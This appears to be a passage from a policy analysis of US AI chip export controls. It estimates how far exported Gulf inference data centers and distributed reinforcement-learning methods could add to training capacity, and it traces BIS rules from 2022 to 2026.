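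Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, since Epoch's figures put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch reports, the gap had widened to about 3,000 times by March 2026. Internet training would have to grow faster than that to catch up, and Epoch found that it had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Covenant-72B fell short of that trend. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier, while the trend would have produced an increase of about 40 times.

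Epoch thinks that training a frontier model over the internet is technically feasible and that the difficulty is getting enough chips. The Covenant network had at most about 160 B200s contributing if each participant brought the minimum of eight. Epoch estimates, based on the size of earlier volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network, that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips remain relevant because the new methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need.

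Unlike these volunteers, operators of exported data centers already have thousands of advanced chips, and a single company may run several sites. They may lack the very fast fiber in Epoch's 10-gigawatt plan, but DiLoCo makes such fiber less important.

### Sending new weights to distant rollout sites

When reinforcement learning uses a distant rollout site, the learner sends new weights to the site, and the site sends rollouts back. The weights are usually the larger transfer. A batch of 8,192 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each comes to about 0.7 gigabytes if the site sends 8 bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability. Some developers also collect records of the model's internal choices, which take up more space.

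A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer can shrink the transfer a hundredfold, these times fall to 1.6 seconds and under three minutes.

Such a reduction is possible because most weights on the rollout chips do not change from one step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute this to small weight updates and the limited precision of the usual 16-bit format. That format keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so it can represent a weight of 1.000 or 1.008 but nothing between them. Reinforcement learning typically adjusts a weight by only a few millionths at a time, because larger adjustments make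 training unstable. The learner keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. When it rounds that copy to 16 bits for the rollout chips, about 99 percent of the weights come out the same as before. The learner can send only the ones that differ, and the rollout chips end up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer.

Three other papers found similar patterns. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) placed rollout chips in up to four regions of the world. *AREAL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested links from 0.1 to 10 gigabits per second. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sent weights between two of Amazon's cloud regions. The table shows the largest model for which each paper reported a reduction in the amount of data.

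| Test | Parameters | Share of weights that changed | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | about 1% | 130-fold |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | about 1% | 79-fold |
| Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | under 2% | 16-fold |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 3% (set by the researchers) | 42-fold |

The reduction of more than a hundredfold, from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes per transfer, comes from a live run of a 7-billion-parameter model over the public internet. The smaller reductions in the other rows partly reflect differences in method, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately assumed that more weights would change than they had measured. In six models of different sizes, they found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the weights changed per step early in training. The conclusion does not depend on the largest reduction, because even a twentyfold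 reduction would cut the trillion-parameter transfer to 8 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a synthetic trillion-parameter model, built to measure transfers. Sending a full copy between the two regions took 87.5 minutes, with each server limited to about 5 gigabits per second. Sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds. For comparison, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a report that the Chinese company Moonshot can update all the weights of its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds, using fast connections.

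A transfer of a few minutes matters less when each training step is long. In one system for training Kimi K2, generating the rollouts took 12,202 seconds, or 87 percent of the step. The whole step took nearly four hours, so a 300-second transfer would add about 2 percent. Transfers slow training more for small models with short responses. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model generates its rollouts in 45 seconds, but a full transfer takes 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. Their system used smaller transfers that ran while the chips were generating text, and it came within 9 percent of the speed of a single well-connected data center.

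The clearest evidence comes from a commercial product. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter coding model, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, generated the rollouts at data centers in the United States and Europe. After every step, the learner uploaded the changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each site downloaded them and rebuilt the full weights. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes", a few thousandths of the size of the full model at 16 bits. Cursor used a 4-bit format for much of the model, and its coarser rounding may have left even more of the rounded weights unchanged.

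The rollout sites needed no direct connection to the learner. Cursor's learner kept running through several partial or full outages of the inference service and other supporting services. The model's score on Cursor's own test of coding tasks rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent, close to the 63.9 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though part of the gain came from additional pretraining. Some of the work needed ordinary processors rather than AI chips, because each attempt at a coding task ran in its own virtual computer.

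### What old weights do to learning

Distant sites keep generating rollouts with old weights while new ones are being sent. Li and colleagues found little harm from a lag of one update. Epoch AI reports that developers often allow a lag of two to five updates, but Ruan and colleagues keep theirs to one because they think longer delays reduce quality.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. More than 800 contributing machines generated rollouts, using four times as much compute as the learner. But Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They do not know whether the distance between the machines or some other flaw in the training caused this.

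For a large model, the distance between data centers adds little to the age of the weights. If a step takes hours and a transfer takes minutes, most of the lag comes from long rollouts that began before the last update. Developers have to deal with this lag even when all the chips are in one building.

The learner is harder to divide. Miahi and Belilovsky used DiLoCo to spread it over four groups of chips and found that this worked for models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, the rollouts became outdated as each group trained alone, so the groups could train for only four to eight steps between exchanges, compared with up to 500 in pretraining. Sending only the values large enough to matter made each exchange 17 times smaller, which partly offset the need for more frequent exchanges. Their 7-billion-parameter example, with 50 seconds of computing between exchanges, still needed about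 2.6 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time. Sending weights to the rollout chips needed only 0.2 gigabits per second.

### What a group of inference sites could train

An operator with ten inference sites of 2,000 H100s each, joined by links of 10 gigabits per second, could generate rollouts for a trillion-parameter model with little difficulty. After each training step, a learner at another location would send each site 20 to 100 gigabytes of weight updates, which would take 16 to 80 seconds per site. The sites could also generate training text, which doesn't require updated weights.

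Pretraining with DiLoCo is possible but less efficient. Each site has to hold the whole model and its optimizer states. For a trillion parameters, these take up about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 125 H100s even without intermediate results, but a site with 2,000 chips has ample room. Extrapolating from Epoch's figure for eight sites suggests that ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute as one, so the 20,000 chips would be equivalent to roughly 13,000 in a single cluster.

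This assumes that all the chips within each site have fast links to one another. Inference does not require this, so a builder might save money by using fast links only within small groups of chips. If each group had only 250 chips, the operator would have 80 islands instead of ten. By the same extrapolation, the 20,000 chips would be equivalent to about 8,500. The network inside an inference site may therefore limit its use for training more than the network between sites does.

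A single large site, or several linked by dedicated fiber, is still the only proven way to pretrain a frontier model. The largest public run with a low-communication method used about 1/200 of the compute in the 10²⁶ example, and a developer who relied on the method at full scale would risk wasting months of work on all the chips. Frontier reinforcement learning also needs a well-connected learner, but by the earlier estimates the learner uses about a third of the chip time or less. An operator with one good training cluster could therefore run the rest of the reinforcement learning work at inference sites almost anywhere.

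## How much training capacity an exported data center holds

An exported inference site can generate rollouts and training text without any alteration. To update a model's weights as well, its operator has to rearrange the site, and the hedge's third premise depends on how long that takes. The *latent training capacity* of a site built or licensed for inference is the training it could carry out if its use changed:

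latent capacity = N × S × u × (T − d).

N is the number of chips the operator diverts, S the rated speed of each chip, u the utilization they reach in training, T the length of the period, and d the time needed to switch them to training. An exporter can get N and S from the sales contract but has to estimate d.

### What an operator would have to change

The Gulf agreements cover some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, so the chips would not prevent training there, but the network might. Nvidia sells the GB300, the chip that the US government approved for the Gulf in 2025, in racks that link 72 chips at high speed. One rack is enough to serve a large model, but a pretraining run on 100,000 chips needs fast connections among about 1,400 racks, and a site built only for inference may lack them. To add them later, the operator has to order switches and fiber and take parts of the site out of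 service. In the meantime, it could use low-communication training and lose some efficiency.

Training also strains the power supply. In pretraining, all the chips compute and wait in step, so the site's electricity use rises and falls sharply. If a 200-megawatt site draws 30 percent less while its chips wait, the load drops by 60 megawatts and returns within seconds, thousands of times a day. Generators and transformers handle such swings poorly. Inference rarely causes them, because different groups of chips answer different users and their peaks mostly cancel out. Batteries can absorb the swings. As a stopgap, software can run meaningless arithmetic on the waiting chips, which keeps the load steady but wastes electricity.

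Storage is a smaller problem. Ten trillion tokens of text take up a few dozen terabytes. The operator also has to save the model's state regularly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each save of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 10 terabytes, but a thousand servers writing 10 gigabytes each to their own disks can finish in seconds.

Good training software, such as Nvidia's Megatron Core, is free to download, but running it at scale takes skill. If each chip fails once in five years, a site with 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes. A failure at an inference site interrupts a few users, but in conventional pretraining it stops the whole run until the software restarts it without the broken part. Engineers who can't automate restarts will lose much of their chip time to them.

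The UAE is short of such engineers. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI workers studied there, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States and over 90 percent in Israel. The UAE can hire abroad, but the war with Iran has made that harder. The UAE's own models have had mixed reviews. Critics who spoke anonymously to the German broadcaster DW (2026) called the results of the language model Jais "surprisingly poor", and independent researchers said claims for the reasoning model K2 Think overstated its performance. A weak national model matters less than it once did because an operator can start from a downloaded one, as Cognition did with Kimi K3, but the missing experience is harder to acquire.

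The operator also has to take chips away from customers. It can take idle chips immediately, but its contracts commit it to keep providing the chips on long leases.

The table gives rough estimates of how long each change would take, based on the kind of work involved rather than on records of actual conversions.

| Requirement | At a site built for inference | Time to add |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network between racks | Often thin | 3 to 9 months |
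| Storage | Mostly adequate | Days to weeks |
| Power that tolerates synchronized loads | Often lacking | Days with software, 3 to 12 months with batteries |
| Training software | Missing but free | Weeks to run it, months to run it well |
| Experienced staff | Missing, unless an AI developer runs the site | 6 months to 2 years |
| Starting model | Available for download | Days |
| Chips free of customers | Depends on demand and contracts | None for idle chips, months for leased ones |

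An operator can work on all of these at the same time, so the slowest one sets d. The change might take a few weeks if the site already has a full network and an experienced AI developer as its tenant, but it could take a year or more with a thin network and an inexperienced operator. Building a new site usually takes even longer. In Just Security's model, a new 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took an average of about 22 months to connect before the war.

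Gulf sites may be nearer the fast end than the word "inference" suggests. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) described the main campus in Abu Dhabi as a hub for both training and inference. Marks says in *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, that Saudi data centers are also in a position to do both. A landlord hoping to rent to either kind of customer has good reason to pay for the full network at the start.

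### What the Gulf was promised and what it has

Patel and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the US agreement with the UAE guaranteed the country 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, would keep 100,000 of them, and American companies would get the rest. At the same time, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on the first gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus. According to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, the first part would open in 2026, probably with 100,000 chips.

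Export approvals came slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips needed for a gigawatt of capacity. Humain had just announced plans to buy 600,000 chips. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

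That month the department changed its policy. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its rule in the Federal Register, lets UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The eight include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The rule lists recipients but sets no quota, so it does not preserve the planned four-to-one split between American companies and G42. Other companies in the UAE still need a license or a place on the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.

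By then the war was delaying the campus as well. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites around the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Splitting up the campus would make pretraining somewhat less efficient but would hardly affect rollouts.

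Work on the original campus continued anyway. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, G42's data center company announced on December 8, 2026 that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, 200 megawatts is enough for 100,000 chips, the number planned for the first phase, but the buildings' completion doesn't show that the chips have been installed.

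Saudi Arabia and Qatar are further behind. In Saudi Arabia, Humain received some chips in December 2025. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain plans to install about 27,000 more, starting in late 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Qatar's agreement dates only from November 23. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) says the department will authorize up to 300,000 chips through 2028. Of these, 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar, and 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company.

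If everything the three countries have announced gets built, the amounts will be far larger. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* puts the total at 8 to 10 gigawatts, or 4 to 5 million chips at the institute's ratio. So far, public evidence supports at most tens of thousands of delivered chips.

### From chips to training runs

Take 100,000 chips that each perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200. If they train at 35 percent utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform

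100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A single year of G42's planned allocation could therefore match Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about ten weeks.

The comparison with today's frontier is less certain because developers rarely publish the size of their runs. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch reported, they reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The true figure may well be lower, since OpenAI, for one, went 18 months without a new pretrained base model. The table compares several quantities of Gulf chips with both numbers, assuming that all the chips perform like B200s and work together.

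| Chips | Source of the number | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with the trend for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | G42's approval of November 2025 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times | 5% |
| 100,000 | G42's planned share for one year | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 300,000 | Qatar's approval through 2028 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 4 times | 42% |
| 500,000 | The UAE's planned total for one year | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 times | 70% |

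If the trend holds, a single frontier run would take about two years on G42's 100,000 chips, and the model would be outdated before it was finished. The same run would take less than five months on all 500,000 chips. G42's ability to train a frontier model therefore depends heavily on the planned split between American companies and G42. Neither the chips G42 had received by mid-2026 nor those in its 2025 approval could support a competitive pretraining run, while the whole planned campus could support several at once.

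These figures overstate what a converted site could achieve, because they are calculated as if every chip went to one run that works the first time, with none used for experiments. But an operator who starts from a downloaded model can skip most of the pretraining, and for that operator even 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning would be a large project.

### Substitution and the case for counting everything

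Chips imported for inference can increase a country's training capacity even if they only run inference, because they free other chips for training. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s, with 60,000 serving users and 40,000 training models. It then imports 60,000 H20s, which generate text about as fast as H100s. The H20s take over serving users, so the country can train on all 100,000 H100s, two and a half times as many as before. Inspecting the H20s would not reveal this increase, because they would all be running inference as the seller intended.

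This is substitution. Its size has a limit:

chips freed = the smaller of the imports and the country's own chips now running inference,

if one imported chip does the inference work of one domestic chip. Imports beyond that point add only inference. Fewer chips come free if the new supply attracts new users, or if the work involves long prompts, which H20s read slowly. The Gulf states have few other advanced chips to free, so for them substitution is minor. China has many, some of its own making and some from Nvidia, and there it could be the main effect.

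If substitution matters, it makes sense to count a rival's total computing power rather than sort its chips by purpose. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, shortly before President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, adds up the computing power that each country would obtain from chips made in 2026. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory. With no sales and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much computing power as China if developers used 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they could use 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newer chips support but the H200 does not. If the United States sold H200s without any limit, it would get only 1.3 to 4.0 times as much as China with 8-bit numbers and 2.1 to 6.7 times as much with 4-bit ones, depending mostly on how many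 H200s China wanted to buy.

The drop is this steep because China makes so few chips. IFP expected China's 2026 output to be 1 to 2 percent of America's. Imports would add to Chinese chips rather than replace them, especially since Beijing can require its companies to keep buying from Huawei. This contradicts the hope, which Leicht takes seriously, that sales would slow China's own chip industry. IFP also estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as America's best at about 50 percent higher cost.

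IFP's lower figures describe a policy that nobody adopted. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. 879,000 H200s can do about as much arithmetic as 390,000 B200s, nearly four times G42's planned yearly share. But few of them seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters later heard that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. The approvals still matter because deliveries could resume.

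Total computing power also depends on what is measured. IFP measures arithmetic performance, which is usually what limits training. By that measure, a million H20s equal 150,000 H100s, but by memory bandwidth they equal nearly 1.2 million. Counting only arithmetic would understate how many better training chips the H20s could free up by taking over text generation. A limit on total computing power also still faces Leicht's objection that Beijing would see it as aimed at China's wider economy.

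### The hedge in numbers

A small model shows how these effects change the exporter's position. Let the exporter have 10 units of training capacity and the recipient 2, and let the exports amount to 4. If a share c of the exports converts to training, the exporter's lead is

lead = 10 ÷ (2 + 4c).

The exporter's lead in training capacity is 5 to 1 if none of the exports are converted to training, 2.5 to 1 if half are, and 1.7 to 1 if all are. The lead can also be expressed as how long ago the exporter had the recipient's present capacity. If capacity grows fivefold a year, the three ratios correspond to twelve months, about seven months, and less than four months.

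In the model, the exporter has 10 units at home whether or not it exports. But if factories can't make enough chips for everyone, the 4 exported units would otherwise have stayed at home, and the lead without exports would have been 14 to 2, or 7 to 1. IFP makes a similar point about the H200, which competes with Nvidia's newer chips for memory and factory capacity. In a shortage, the exporter gives up some of its lead even if every foreign site is used only for inference.

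The ratio depends heavily on who runs the exported chips. When an American company trains an AI model at its own site in Abu Dhabi, the exported capacity goes on the exporter's side. The table applies the model to several cases. In the bottom row, the recipient also has 2 units of its own chips, which serve users throughout.

| Who runs the exported chips | None converts | Half converts | All converts |
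|---|---|---|---|
| The exporter's companies | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Four-fifths the exporter's companies, as in the UAE plan | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Two-thirds the exporter's companies, as in Qatar | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| The recipient's companies | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| The recipient's companies, with substitution | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A ban on training would protect very little at sites that American companies own and control, because converting those sites to training helps the exporter. The danger is that the host government could seize a site or force the company to train for it. That would move the case from the top row to the fourth and reduce the lead from 7 to 1.7. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites point to a different danger, that everyone loses the capacity.

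A partner's own company, such as G42 or QAI, belongs in the fourth row, but a fall in the exporter's lead to 1.7 does less harm when the other country is friendly than when it is an adversary. The exporter might lose some customers to the partner's models. It would have a security problem if the partner changed sides or rented the chips to a rival. If a rival with 2 units of its own rented half of the exported chips for training, the exporter's lead over that rival would fall to 2.5. Marks points out that Chinese developers, who are short of chips, would be the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity.

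The bottom row applies to sales to a rival. The lead falls by half even if every imported chip is used only for inference, as the seller intended. If the rival also stopped serving its users, it could train with all 8 units and reduce the lead to 1.25. A promise not to train on the imported chips is therefore worth much less from a country with a large AI industry of its own than from one without.

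### Whether conversion comes in time

The recipient may have no reason to convert until AI progress gives it one. Suppose a breakthrough convinces governments that the best model will decide the competition, and that the period in which this matters lasts T months. If conversion takes d months, the exported chips contribute to training only for the rest of the period. The exporter's lead in total training over the period is

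lead = 10T ÷ (2T + 4(T − d)),

or 5 to 1 if d is longer than T.

| Time to convert | Decisive period of 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

A slow conversion protects the exporter well only if the competition is decided quickly. People who expect sudden AI progress therefore have less reason to worry about sites that need a new network than about sites that a skilled tenant could switch to training in a few weeks. Growth at home also protects the exporter. If it stopped exporting and doubled its domestic capacity, it would lead by 3.3 to 1 even after a full conversion.

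But the AI progress that prompts a conversion may also shorten it. AI agents already write software for training clusters, and better ones could supply much of the engineering skill that the Gulf lacks, though they can't install fiber or deliver batteries. As agents improve, d will depend less on staff and more on the equipment the builder installed at the start, which the exporter can at least specify before shipping the chips.

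### Whether busy chips are too valuable to divert

An operator who converts a site to training gives up the income from its users. According to one argument, if AI services are as valuable as investors hope, no operator will drop paying customers to gamble on a training run. Marks offers some support for this, noting that American laboratories have already committed to most of their training capacity through 2027, few developers have announced plans to train in the Gulf, and contracts for inference there are much larger.

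The lost income would be modest for a state. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips earn $720 million in 100 days. Losing that would hurt a small cloud company, but it is under 3 percent of the $30 billion price that Stan gives for the Abu Dhabi campus. A government that believed the best model would decide its future could accept the loss. Losing American goodwill and later chip shipments would probably hurt the UAE more than losing the rent.

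High demand for AI makes chips more valuable for serving users, but it also makes a better model more valuable. Frontier developers could use all their chips to serve customers, yet they still set many aside for training and experiments. An operator can divert part of a site, starting with the chips that earn least, which might be a tenth of the site, or half of it at night. In the traffic that *ROSE* replayed, most of the serving chips' computing capacity went unused.

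Gulf sites may have spare capacity. Marks doubts that regional customers and foreign companies will fill the capacity that Humain plans. In *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues quote Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warning that without long commitments from Western companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". G42's data center company told the same reporters that it had seen no slowdown in demand. If Ma is right, the owners of the empty servers will look for any paying work, including training.

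The objection is strongest for sites that American companies have leased for years, because the operator would have to break contracts with the customers it most needs. It is weaker for chips that G42 or a government agency holds for its own use. It has no force against substitution, where the imported chips keep serving customers and the domestic ones are used for training.

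## How US export rules have treated training and inference

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license. Since 2022 it has mostly judged them by their speed. It has tied licenses directly to whether the customer would train models only once, in a May 2025 policy statement. Its latest rule, from November 2026, depends on how much computing power a foreign data center supplies to Chinese companies.

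### Chip limits in 2022 and 2023

The rule of October 2022 required a license for chips going to China if they reached two limits, one for arithmetic and one for the links to other chips. For arithmetic, BIS multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. It now calls the result *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

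An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

The 2022 rules restricted only chips that reached both 4,800 on the rules' measure of arithmetic performance and 600 gigabytes a second in link speed. Nvidia therefore sold versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links in China, as the A800 and H800. The slower links made the chips less useful for training but did not prevent it, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

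In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to trigger the license requirement. For slower chips, BIS also looked at "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the main threshold, and that consumer chips got an exemption.

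| Chip | TPP | Links | Memory bandwidth | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Free to export | License needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | License needed | License needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Free to export | License needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Free to export | Free to export |

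The H20 fell about 1 percent short of a 2023 limit, which covered chips of its performance density with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 or more. Neither rule measured memory bandwidth or memory size, which are the H20's strengths.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists among measures meant to slow China's AI and chip industries. The controls applied to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could no longer buy it for its own processors, but Nvidia could still ship H20s with the memory already attached.

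### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip controls to most of the world in January 2025. It divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between was capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, companies could obtain more by qualifying as "validated end users", a status with security and reporting conditions. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not need a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

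The caps applied whether the chips trained models or served users. At 35 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A middle-tier country that used its whole allowance for one training run could therefore have trained a model with as much compute as the largest American models of early 2025, or somewhat less.

The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the weights were published. The threshold was based on training compute, but the control would have affected inference, because a data center has to hold a model's weights to run it. An American developer would have needed a license, or one of the exceptions for companies from the United States and its allies, to serve a controlled model from a middle-tier country.

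BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, that it would not enforce it.

### The one document about training

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that companies might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train AI models for Chinese companies. A license might also be needed if a provider that already had the chips began to use them this way.

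A license was also required only if the exporter knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company that trains an ordinary chatbot can truthfully say it has no such purpose, even if the army later uses the model. BIS did forbid exporters to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would make a license necessary. It also threatened to blacklist foreign companies even if they had broken no rule.

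The guidance does not mention inference. It describes training as feeding large amounts of data into a model while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. In a reinforcement learning system, the learner does this, while the chips that generate rollouts only run the model forward. A foreign provider that only generated rollouts could have argued that it was not training anything, even if it produced most of the data a Chinese model learned from. That argument was weaker for American citizens and companies, because a separate clause covered any support that "may assist" training.

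Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that when BIS announced its new policy, it warned about American chips being used for both "training and inference" of Chinese models. The guidance itself set out a possible license requirement only for training.

### The H20 reversals

A month earlier, in April 2025, the government had told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2023 limits had not covered these properties, which make the H20 good at inference. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, rather than their use for inference.

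In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses after all, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The chip had gone from unrestricted to blocked to licensed in four months without any change in its design. Few sales followed because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on January 15. BIS had previously presumed it would deny license applications for such chips, but it would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes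 a second. Both limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example along with the H200.

An applicant had to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China could not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from American buyers.
- The total TPP of a product sold to China could not exceed half the total sold to American customers since its launch.
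- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The applicant had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and describe how the buyer would keep out military users.
- Cloud providers and their customers could not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the license application had not named, unless BIS agreed.

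The supply conditions address one drawback of exports, that chips sent abroad are not available in the United States. But the cap does not stop a buyer from using the chips for training. If Americans had bought two million H200s, China could buy one million, enough for several clusters as large as those frontier developers use.

The condition on weights comes closest to treating training differently from inference, since no similar condition applies to models that the chips only run. It restricts who may receive a trained model, but the buyer may still train one. It is unclear whether weights count as "trained on" H200s if the H200s generated the rollouts and a learner elsewhere updated the weights. The rule's provisions on cloud services cover training and inference together and require the facility to limit access to both.

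For the first time, a published rule limited the memory bandwidth of a complete AI chip, but its definition counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory chip. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU reads its built-in SRAM at 150 terabytes a second, over 20 times the limit, but that bandwidth would not count. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips on sale in the United States in January 2026, so the policy may not cover the LPU anyway.

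BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China by May, but few seem to have arrived before Nvidia stopped shipping H200s there in November 2026. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, which is still enough to be useful for training. At 35 percent utilization, 10,000 H200s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, three times the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk.

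### What Chinese developers did with foreign data centers

While these rules were changing, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The renter never receives the chip, so BIS considered that nothing had crossed a border.

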